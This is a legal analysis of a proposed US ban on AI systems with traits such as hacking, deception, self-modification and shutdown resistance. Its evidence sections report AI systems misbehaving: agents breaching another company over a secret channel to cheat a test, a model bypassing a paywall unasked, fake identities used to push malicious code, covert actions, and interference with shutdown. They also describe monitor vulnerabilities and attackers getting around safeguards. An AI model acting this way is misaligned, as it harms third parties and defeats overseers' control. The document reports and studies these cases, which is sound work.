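
A court would give the press release very little weight. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court warned that a single legislator's remarks, even those of a bill's sponsor, do not control how judges read a law. A press release is weaker evidence than a speech in Congress, because other members who vote for the bill may never have seen the release. This one is also meant to alarm people. The phrase "can automate research" may well be a shortened version of a sentence that included "parts of."

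The press release is also weak evidence that AI models can automate research, because Sanders and Casar, who make that claim, are not AI researchers. Prosecutors would have to bring evidence about a particular model.

But Schlangen qualifies the claim with "according to the sponsors' own description", and that narrower claim holds up. Sanders and Casar told the public that today's models can automate AI research, and they wrote a bill against systems that can do so. They could say that they exaggerated in the press release, that the bill uses "automate" more strictly than they did, or that they do want to ban today's frontier models. They can't reasonably stand by the press release, read "automate" the same way in both places, and promise that the bill wouldn't ban today's models.

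They might accept the conclusion. In the earlier release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, dated 3 September, Casar said that in four years the world had gone from the first ChatGPT to "AI models so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". In the next sentence, he said Congress should "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control". Together, these sentences amount to a call to ban some existing models. They support Schlangen's conclusion better than the line about automating research does, because they don't depend on what "automate" means.

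Sanders sounded more concerned with future systems. In the same release, he wanted companies to stop making their AI more powerful for now and a ban on creating systems "that humanity cannot fully control". He and Casar may have had slightly different bans in mind, or perhaps neither was trying to be legally precise in a release about an unfinished bill.

The sponsors have firmer support for what they wrote about hacking, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already admitted to the break-ins. A lab could dispute which of its models were involved, or whether a later version had the same ability, but it would struggle to argue that a model that had broken into another company's computers lacked the capacity to do so. If hacking is a listed trait and one trait is enough, Schlangen's conclusion follows for at least those models, regardless of how a court reads "automate".

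### Could a company comply by removing the trait?

The sponsors' best answer may be that they meant companies to repair such models. In their September summary, Sanders and Casar reserved destruction for superintelligence and spoke only of removing lesser dangers. On this view, the trait ban would work much like a safety recall, in which a carmaker fixes a car's brakes and the car returns to the road.

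But a power to supervise removal does not permit a company to own the system in the meantime. Possessing illegal drugs is a crime even though police supervise their destruction. Congress can explicitly let people comply after the fact, as it did in 1968 when it gave owners of unregistered machine guns thirty days to register them without fear of prosecution. Schlangen's account of the trait ban mentions nothing similar, and the summary's line about removal would be a weak defense for a company facing criminal charges.

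Timing is also a problem, because by the time tests reveal a trait, the company has already developed the model and possesses it, both of which the ban forbids. Even if the company removed the trait the next day, it would already have had a banned system.

The plan for charters is a stronger argument against Schlangen's reading. If every frontier model had a banned trait, the department would have few frontier models to approve. Judges read a law as a whole, and they would be reluctant to conclude that Congress had created a cabinet department to license products that the same law made illegal. That is a good reason to read the banned traits narrowly, so that a capable general-purpose model could sometimes pass.

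It has limits, though. The department could still license very large models with none of the traits. A weather-forecasting model might qualify, as might a chatbot that was bad at hacking and not much use to AI researchers. The charter system would then have a purpose, though a smaller one than the sponsors seem to imagine. It is also easier for judges to choose the stricter meaning of a vague word like "automate" than to explain away a plain one like "hack".

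### Does Casar's assurance answer Reason?

Casar said, according to Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was right. But Schlangen objects to the trait ban, which has no computing threshold, so a model too small for the pause could still be illegal.

The word "all" also makes the assurance easy to keep. A law that banned every frontier model in the country but allowed spam filters, chess programs and weather forecasts would not stop all AI. Casar's statement is therefore compatible with Schlangen's claim, which is about what frontier labs develop.

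Casar presumably expects medical AI to remain legal, given his hopes for medical breakthroughs, but some of it might not. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed a drug-discovery model to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it generated about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. A model like that could help find new medicines but might also have the bill's weapons trait.

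## Do AI systems in use in 2026 have the traits the bill would ban?

Schlangen accepted the sponsors' claims about what today's models can do. Better evidence exists, but it covers AI research and hacking more fully than weapons, and Anthropic has withheld some of the most useful parts.

A model that shows an ability in a test has that ability, but it may still fail at the real task. Tests are often easier than real life because they have a clear goal and nobody defends the target. Safeguards, by contrast, can make a model look less capable than it is. Companies often keep versions of their models for testing that refuse far fewer requests than the public ones do. A company with such a version has the ability even if the public version refuses to use it.

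### Speeding up AI research

METR's evaluators were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary of the assessment, METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

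The estimate of a doubled pace comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Some of the evidence also comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz grants that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared and no other change in the rate. Whether a model was released hardly matters for the bill, which also covers internal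 use.

The index measures performance on tasks with a clear goal and a clear way to score the answer. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, warns that the findings may not carry over to messier work. But Lorica considers the main result significant, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

METR's evaluators were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and they guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution, so AI would cut the time for a given improvement by 40%. The same arithmetic gives a cut of about 23% if the pace rose only 1.4 times and about 53% if it tripled, so a prosecutor and a defense lawyer could each find a figure in that range to support their case.

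Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, telling METR that it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the evaluators' expectations biased their findings.

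The most important finding for interpreting the word "automate" concerns AI's independence rather than its speed. Bot Mutiny says METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. Researchers at Anthropic did describe "signs of life", meaning hints that such contributions might come soon.

In a public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the report put the central estimate just under twofold and called it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the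 company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for accelerated research.

Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold in its safety policy, which applies to a speed-up the company either observes or expects. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said it was relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so the company's lawyers presumably chose those words carefully.

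The filing would help Anthropic in a case under the bill, which bans systems for a capacity they have now, but it would not settle the case. Anthropic set its threshold for its own purposes, and it differs from the bill's. A model could "greatly accelerate" research in the ordinary sense without reaching Anthropic's threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company's "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed.

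Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred from this indirect evidence that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. In a simple model where output depends equally on coding and everything else, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If coding counts for only a third, output exactly doubles. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and if AI writes wordier code than people do, the true gain is smaller.

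### Can one model do research by itself?

All these estimates describe a company, whereas the bill bans particular systems. A prosecutor could not use Anthropic's average pace to prove that any one model has a banned trait, because the staff used several models and also improved their own methods. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested individual models on how well they decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result.

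The eight research problems included choosing data for training a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested described each experiment in words. Another AI, the same one for every participant, wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard.

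Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it typically needed less than half the chip time to reach the same result. The estimate has a wide range, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it took 14 months to double.

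The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of a recent acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the research literature, but none of the human submissions had one either. The models were worse than the best experts at judging whether an improvement was real or just luck.

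The problems also gave the models a clear score to measure their progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four problems, the efficiency of two Anthropic models fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models also did not choose what to study. *TASTE*, an August 2026 paper by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested a skill closer to choosing what to study by asking models to pick one proposal for safety research from each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

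One of Jaffe and Sherburn's side experiments is closer to what the bill describes. They had an older model, Opus 4.8, do all the work itself, from planning the experiments to writing and running the code. It was about 0.8 times as efficient as the best human attempts, which had help from an AI programmer. So an AI that has since been surpassed could already work through a small research problem from beginning to end, once someone gave it the problem and a chip.

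In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on alignment, the study of how to make AI behave as people intend. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People had already identified these failures and found ways to measure them, which is often a large part of the work. The experiment is still awkward for the bill's sponsors. They ought to welcome research that makes models less deceptive, but their bill could ban the agents for being able to do it.

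If "automate" means doing most of the process with little human direction, the public evidence suggests that 2026 models do not qualify. People still choose the problems and are still needed for the most important parts of training. If automating any substantial part of the process is enough, the leading models clearly qualify. Whether they "greatly accelerate" the process is less clear, but many judges would probably think that cutting the time by 40% was enough.

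### Hacking

The best-known evidence is the OpenAI incident of July 2026. Common Dreams, drawing on the Washington Post, reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents tried to breach another AI company while looking for the answers to a test. That company was Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. The agents communicated through a secret message board. Sanders's office said that they sent tens of thousands of messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

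The sponsors quoted a few of those messages, including "We should obey collective". Such messages are weak evidence of what the agents could do, because language models readily produce dramatic sentences. The attack itself is better evidence because, although the test was artificial, Hugging Face was a real company with its own defenses. The sponsors describe this kind of behavior as outside the systems' intended purpose. METR has since investigated the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the incident.

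OpenAI might point out that it took more than a thousand agents, and that a single agent might have failed. But a court could treat the whole group as one system, since OpenAI built and ran it. Even if the court considered only one agent, the number of agents would be a weak defense, because anyone with enough chips can run a thousand copies of a model without giving it new abilities.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had directed the company's Claude models in attacks on about thirty organizations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. The attackers got around the models' safeguards. Claude sometimes claimed successes it had not achieved, so the attackers could not leave it unsupervised.

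A milder case might also count as a "hack" if the word is read broadly. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, says that Anthropic confirmed that Claude had bypassed a paywall to get vote totals from Georgia during an internal statistics project. Nobody had asked it to. Anthropic said that Claude reached no voter registration system and no individual voters' records. Most people would call this dodging a fee, but if a person did it, a prosecutor might treat it as unauthorized access to a computer.

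Companies can monitor and stop their agents, but monitoring does not remove the ability and sometimes fails. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version OpenAI had been running up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has since fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

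The leading agents of 2026 would probably meet even a strict definition of the hacking trait, one that required a system to break into defended computers without a person directing each step. A loose definition would also cover the Georgia episode.

### Weapons

The evidence on weapons is harder to interpret because nobody can ethically test whether an AI helps someone make a working one, so researchers test parts of the job instead. In one test, described in the report on Claude Opus 4's abilities and risks (its "system card") that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic put stricter protections on the model because it could not rule out that they were necessary, which requires less evidence than concluding that the model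 was dangerous.

A good plan does not guarantee good laboratory work. In February 2026, the research group Active Site reported on a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. A combined analysis suggested a modest benefit, with success about 1.4 times as likely with AI, but could not rule out no benefit.

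Those participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial is a poor guide to what a beginner could do with the best models at the end of 2026. But it shows why a high score on a written test should not count as proof of uplift in the laboratory, where novices drop things and contaminate their samples without noticing.

The sponsors' remark that people had recently used AI to create new viruses is true in a limited sense. In 2025, King and colleagues used Evo, a model trained on genomes instead of ordinary text, to design about 300 viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of them worked. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans and other animals from its training data, and skilled biologists built and tested the designs. This work is far from producing a pandemic weapon, but Evo is a specialist model with public weights, so the trait ban might cover it even though the bill's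 pause might not.

Whether 2026 models have this trait depends on how much help with building a weapon counts. No public trial has shown that a 2026 model can enable someone to build a weapon they couldn't have built otherwise. But by 2025 the leading models could give real help with part of the design, as can some ordinary tools for chemistry and biology. For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle for most people is getting the uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply.

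### Deception

Experiments can easily show that AI can deceive people. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) ran an online quiz with more than 1,200 participants, in which either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk players into particular answers, some of them wrong. The human persuaders earned bonuses for success, but Claude still did better, including when it argued for the wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an old model by 2026, and it deceived people because the experimenters had asked it to.

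Some models deceive people without being asked to. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested models for covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of the test cases. After extra training against this behavior, the rate fell to 0.4%. The drop is good for users, but it mostly reflects a change in what the model is inclined to do, and the model can still lie.

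According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said that in a more recent test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to press a real software maintainer outside the test to accept malicious code. The deception had several parts that had to fit together. The institute said that its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

Of the six traits, the ability to deceive probably covers the most systems. Nearly every chatbot can deceive in the ordinary sense of the word, since it can write a convincing lie on request. Even if "deceive" covered only sustained deception in pursuit of a system's own plan, Mythos 5 would be hard to exclude.

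### Changing its own functions

An AI's ability to modify itself depends largely on what its operators let it access. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues gave a model passages to read and had it write its own study notes, which a training program then used to change the model's weights. Afterward, it correctly answered 47% of questions about the passages without seeing the text again, compared with 33.5% for a model trained on the passages alone. The model had only 7 billion parameters and its weights were public, so a person with a good computer could run it at home.

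The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) repeatedly rewrote the code surrounding a language model, such as its tools for editing files, and kept the versions that did well. Its score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. The model's weights stayed the same, but the system as a whole had clearly changed its functions.

A customer using a frontier model over the internet can't give it access to its weights, because the lab keeps them, but an agent inside the lab might have permission to start training runs. Jaffe and Sherburn's problems included adapting existing models through further training, so the leading models have much of the relevant skill. Whether they also have the capacity depends on whether "capacity" includes permission. If it does, the same model could be legal when customers use it and illegal when the lab lets it start training runs.

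If the ban applied only to systems that change their own weights, it would cover research prototypes and perhaps some agents inside labs. A looser reading would cover most agents on the market, since they can write themselves new tools and edit the instructions they will read next time.

### Resisting shutdown

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the machine was about to shut down. They reported that several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the problems, even when instructed not to. In some versions of the experiment, a model did so up to 97% of the time.

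Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, argued that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. When they made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting. This is a good reason not to treat the original result as evidence of a will to survive. It is less useful as a defense under the bill, because a model that stops interfering when the instructions are clearer is still capable of interfering.

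Still, those models only had to deal with a shutdown script in an environment the experimenters had built. Escaping a lab that was trying to switch a model off would take much more, perhaps including the model copying itself to a machine the lab doesn't control. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested the skills a model would need for this in 20 groups of tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usually succeeded within ten attempts in 15 of the groups but struggled with others, and the institute did not think it could yet copy itself outside a test environment.

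In the July incident, OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for days, which would help a system trying to keep running, but neither the sponsors nor Common Dreams describes an agent resisting an attempt to turn it off. Current models can interfere with a simple shutdown command, but nobody has publicly shown one resisting a determined operator's efforts to shut it down.

### Open-weight models and customers' products

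Open-weight models are generally less capable than the best closed ones, so they are further from the strict versions of the research and weapons traits. Before releasing the open model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as good as it could make it at biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. That version was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3.

But safeguards matter less when the weights are public. Researchers have cheaply removed the refusals from several open models, so a regulator would have to judge an open-weight model by what it can do without them. Other traits require little capability. A small open model can produce a convincing lie, and the model that rewrote its own weights was small enough for a hobbyist to run. A strict reading of all six traits might leave out most open-weight models, but a broad one would cover thousands of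 them.

Whether the ban would cover products built on a model depends partly on what "system" means. Suppose an airline builds a booking assistant on Opus 5.5 and instructs it to discuss only flights. Opus 5.5 can do much of an AI researcher's work, but the assistant mostly can't unless a passenger gets around the instruction. The assistant might fall outside the ban if "system" means the finished product, but if it means the underlying model, every product built on Opus 5.5 has the same traits as Opus 5.5. Falling outside the ban might not help the airline much, because the assistant would stop working if Anthropic had to withdraw the model.

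A coding assistant that runs on a frontier model is much more exposed to the ban than the airline's assistant, because its customers pay mainly for its ability to write code, which also helps with research and hacking.

| Trait | Strongest public evidence | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Small open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Roughly doubled pace at Anthropic; Opus 5.5 more efficient than experts at choosing experiments | "Automate": probably not. "Greatly accelerate": arguable | Yes | Only on a broad reading |
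| Hack into computers | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, for leading agents | Yes | Some, on a broad reading |
| Uplift weapons design | Better written plans with Opus 4; no clear gain for novices in the laboratory | Not publicly shown | Yes | Some specialist models, on a broad reading |
| Deceive humans | Mythos 5 and its fake identities | Yes, for at least one model | Yes, nearly every chatbot | Yes, on a broad reading |
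| Modify its own functions | A small model that helped retrain itself; an agent that rewrote its own code | Only with access to its weights | Yes, most agents | Yes, with the right tools |
| Resist shutdown (probable trait) | Models that interfered with a shutdown script | Not publicly shown | Yes, in tests | Little evidence |

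## Who could be punished, and for what state of mind?

The ban covers anyone who possesses, funds or deploys a model with a banned trait, as well as the lab that built it. In their summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar promised penalties for "any person or entity" that broke the bill's rules or tried to get around them. People would face up to 20 years in prison, and entities the "corporate death penalty".

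Twenty years is the maximum sentence, and Cappelletti says it would apply "in some cases," so a judge could presumably give a minor offender much less. But federal prisoners don't get parole, and good behavior takes only about three years off a 20-year sentence. In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Ganglani (2026) contrasts the bill with the European Union's AI Act, whose largest fine is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. A rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but an executive sentenced to prison has to serve the time personally.

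The sponsors have a good reason to want more than fines. A lab that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions might accept a fine of 7% of its revenue to build it first. If the system then escaped control, there might be no court left to award damages, so the penalty has to deter people beforehand.

### The corporate death penalty

"Corporate death penalty" is a nickname for forcing a company to dissolve. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, takes it to mean the company would also lose its charter and could never do business again. Stoll pointed out in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* that Sanders's office had not explained how the punishment would work or whether the company would have to sell its assets. Ganglani, who wrote after the full text came out, describes it as judicial dissolution, in which a court orders the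 company to close.

In an ordinary dissolution, someone sells the company's property, pays its debts and gives the owners whatever remains. An AI lab's most valuable property may be the weights of its models, but nobody could legally buy them if the models had banned traits. The lab's lenders would have to be repaid from its chips, buildings and contracts.

The word "charter" is also ambiguous. An American corporation exists under a charter from a state, often Delaware, and the bill's AI charter would be a separate federal permission. Without an AI charter, Google would have to stop building frontier models but could keep its search engine and email service. Dissolving Google would close those too, or at least force their sale. A court might prefer to dissolve only the subsidiary that broke the law, if the bill allowed it.

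Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), federal courts have held companies guilty of crimes that employees commit on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. One reckless researcher could therefore, in theory, make a lab with thousands of employees criminally liable.

A criminal case has destroyed a large firm before. In 2002, a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded documents about Enron, a client under investigation. Three years later, when little of the firm was left, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had let the jury convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong.

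### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Reason's second complaint about the drafting is that the criminal penalties "reach reckless violations, not just intentional ones". Most American lawyers would explain the difference with the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Congress never adopted it, but federal courts often borrow its four levels of culpability.

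Suppose a contractor demolishes an old house and kills a man who was asleep inside. If the contractor wanted him dead, the killing was purposeful. If the contractor knew he was there but only wanted to clear the land, it was knowing, because his death was practically certain. If the contractor had heard that people sometimes slept in the house and didn't check, it was reckless. If the possibility never occurred to the contractor, but a reasonable contractor would have checked, it was negligent.

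Recklessness differs from negligence in that the person is aware of the risk. The risk must also be substantial and unjustifiable, and ignoring it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The Code sets no minimum probability of harm. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills four patients in ten if all ten would otherwise die. But someone who loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins it and fires at a friend for fun is reckless, even though the chance of death is lower.

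In most crimes of recklessness, the risk is that somebody will get hurt, but under the trait ban it is presumably that a system has one of the banned traits. An executive could correctly believe that a model would never hurt anyone and still be reckless about whether it could deceive people. It is unclear what would justify taking that risk. The defense might point to the medicines the model could help discover, but a prosecutor would answer that Congress had already weighed the benefits when it banned the trait.

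These mental states usually concern the facts, so a defendant doesn't have to know the law. Someone who knowingly sells heroin is guilty even if they think it is legal. Raising the bill's standard from recklessness to knowledge would not protect a lab that knew what its model could do but misread the bill. A lab that had already tested its model for hacking and deception would often have that knowledge, in which case Reason's complaint would matter little.

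The required state of mind matters much more before training, when a lab can only forecast a model's abilities. A ban on *knowingly* developing a system with a banned trait would let the lab take almost any risk of creating one, and would give it a reason not to test. The sponsors therefore have a good reason to include recklessness, though this doesn't completely remove the incentive to stay ignorant. A person can't consciously disregard a risk they never hear about, and a nervous company might tell its safety staff to stop putting warnings in writing.

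Recklessness would normally not be enough to convict someone of an attempt, because a person can't try to do something without intending to. If prosecutors charged a company with attempting to evade the pause by splitting one large training run into two smaller ones, they would probably have to show that it split the run for that purpose.

Schlangen then turns from recklessness to the people who set policy at federally chartered AI companies. They would presumably decide what to train, how to test it and when to stop. They would often have to rely on forecasts, so a recklessness standard is more likely than a knowledge standard to expose them to punishment.

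American law has sometimes been even stricter with executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. Prosecutors did not have to prove he consciously ignored a risk. He was fined only $250, however, while an AI executive could face 20 years in prison.

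### An executive, an investor and a hobbyist

Suppose an executive approves a three-month training run. A month earlier, the lab's head of safety wrote that the last model sometimes hid its mistakes from its operators and that the new one would probably be better at hiding them. The executive read the warning but thought it was overblown. The finished model deceives its operators.

The executive didn't want a deceptive model and wasn't certain of getting one, so neither purpose nor knowledge fits. Recklessness fits if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. The defense would try to show that other experts disagreed with the warning, or that the executive had paid for extra training against deception. If the executive had received the warning but not read it, the executive would probably have been negligent, which is a step below reckless. If the finished model had none of the traits,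 the executive would have taken the same risk without developing a banned system.

The research trait puts the executive at greater legal risk, because some labs want their models to have it. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An executive who approved a training run to reach such a goal would be acting with purpose, the highest degree of guilt, whether or not anyone had sent a warning.

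The head of safety might also be punished. Ganglani reads the prison term as covering executives and, in principle, the researchers who build the systems. The head of safety understood the risk better than anyone, and would have helped develop the model by continuing to work on it. A cautious lawyer might advise them to resign, and the lab would then lose the employee most worried about deception.

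An investor who buys newly issued shares in the lab gives it money for chips and salaries, which surely counts as funding, but someone who buys existing shares from another investor gives the lab no money. Congress can't punish people for payments that were legal when they made them, but that protection wouldn't cover new payments made after the ban took effect.

The investor's guilt would then depend on what they knew. A fund manager who had read Anthropic's November filing about its research threshold would be aware of some risk that the money would pay for a system with the research trait. A teacher whose pension fund bought the shares probably would not be aware of that risk, and did not choose the investment.

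Under ordinary federal law, a person who helps someone else commit a crime is guilty only if they intend to help the crime succeed, as the Supreme Court explained in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). A separate crime of reckless funding would not require that intent. Investors might stop giving money to frontier labs long before anyone went to court, which may be what the sponsors want.

The hobbyist downloaded an open-weight model in 2025 and keeps it on a home computer. The download was legal, but a ban on possession would apply to keeping the model after the ban took effect. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia seize liquor that a man had bought legally before the state banned possession.

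Suppose the hobbyist once played a bluffing game against the model and lost. They know it can deceive a person, so on a broad reading of that trait they knowingly possess a banned system, even if they have never heard of the bill. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), prosecutors charged a man with possessing an unregistered machine gun because his rifle could fire automatically. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the rifle could do this. The Court did not want to send gun owners to prison for up to ten years over a feature they did not know about.

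*Staples* would help a hobbyist who had only used the model to sort recipes, but not one who had seen it bluff. The second hobbyist's best defense would be that such a small model could never lead to superintelligence, if the court accepted that question as part of the test.

A prosecution is unlikely, and the hobbyist could quickly delete the file. Ganglani reassures people who build apps on top of AI that the real target is the labs training frontier models. The sponsors surely intend this, but hobbyists and app builders would have to trust every future prosecutor to agree. The constitutional rule against vague laws exists partly so that people don't have to rely on such trust.

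### Is the wording too vague?

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away anyone's liberty without due process of law. Courts have inferred from this that a criminal law is void if ordinary people can't tell what it bans, or if it is so vague that police and prosecutors can choose whom to punish.

The best-known recent case is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). It concerned a law that gave felons caught with guns at least 15 years in prison if they had three earlier convictions for serious drug offenses or violent felonies. The law counted burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent felonies, along with any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Prosecutors used that phrase to count Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun.

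The Court struck the phrase down. To apply it, judges had to imagine an ordinary case of a crime, estimate how dangerous that was, and decide how much danger was enough. The Court had tried in several earlier cases but had not found a consistent way to do this.

The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence has some of the same faults. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so a judge would have to imagine how a trait might lead to one and then decide how likely that must be for the ban to apply. But if every listed trait counts automatically, as Schlangen assumes, nobody has to apply the phrase, so it can't make the ban vague. The ban is then broad but fairly clear. It would be narrower and less clear if prosecutors also had to prove that the trait could lead to superintelligence.

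The wording is most vulnerable to challenge if the six traits are only examples. The ban would then look a lot like the law in *Johnson*, with a short list followed by a catch-all, and a court might strike out the catch-all and keep the list. The government could still argue that a jury under the bill would be assessing an actual model and its test results. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the Court's opinion in *Johnson*, objected to making judges assess an imaginary version of the crime, but not to asking juries how risky a defendant's actual conduct was.

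"Greatly accelerate" is safer, because criminal laws often use words of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Court upheld criminal penalties for restraining trade "unduly", even though a businessman might have to guess what a jury would consider undue.

Jurors know roughly what dangerous driving looks like, however, and few have any experience of AI research. They would have to decide how much acceleration counts as "great" and what to compare it with. Suppose a lab's researchers work three times as fast with a new model as with no AI, but only 1.2 times as fast as they did with the previous model. It is not obvious whether the new model has "greatly" accelerated their work.

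A court would probably uphold the phrase and decide hard cases one by one. A lab whose research had sped up tenfold could hardly argue that the word "greatly" gave it no fair warning, though a lab with a 30% speed-up might win on that argument.

The sponsors could reply that the recklessness requirement protects people whom the wording might otherwise trap. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), a case that arose after a truck carrying a flammable chemical exploded in the Holland Tunnel. A regulation required drivers carrying dangerous cargo to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". The Court upheld the regulation, partly because the law punished only people who knowingly broke it.

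Under the bill, an engineer who was genuinely astonished by a model's abilities would also avoid punishment. But a recklessness standard protects defendants less than a knowledge standard, and neither makes it easier to tell what the bill prohibits. An executive may know exactly how much faster the lab's research is going and still not know whether that counts as "greatly".

Agency rules could help more. The new department could define "greatly accelerate" as, say, halving the time needed to solve a fixed set of research problems. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court noted that a village could adopt regulations to clarify its ordinance on shops selling drug paraphernalia.

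A company that followed the department's rules would also have some protection if those rules turned out to be wrong. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Court said that a company accused of polluting a river could defend itself by showing that the government's regulations had misled it.

But the rules would probably come long after the trait ban took effect, so for months or years the labs would have only the bill's text to go by. Courts might not accept the department's definition either. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear law means, unless Congress has given an agency the power to define the term.

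### Are these the penalties for developing nuclear weapons?

Sanders and Casar called the 20-year maximum "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". One nuclear law has the same maximum, but the main one carries a much harsher penalty.

| Law | What it punishes | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system | Recklessness can be enough | Up to 20 years |
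| 42 U.S.C. 2122 and 2272(b) | Helping to develop, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
| 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Joining or supporting a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program | Willful participation or knowing support | Up to 20 years |
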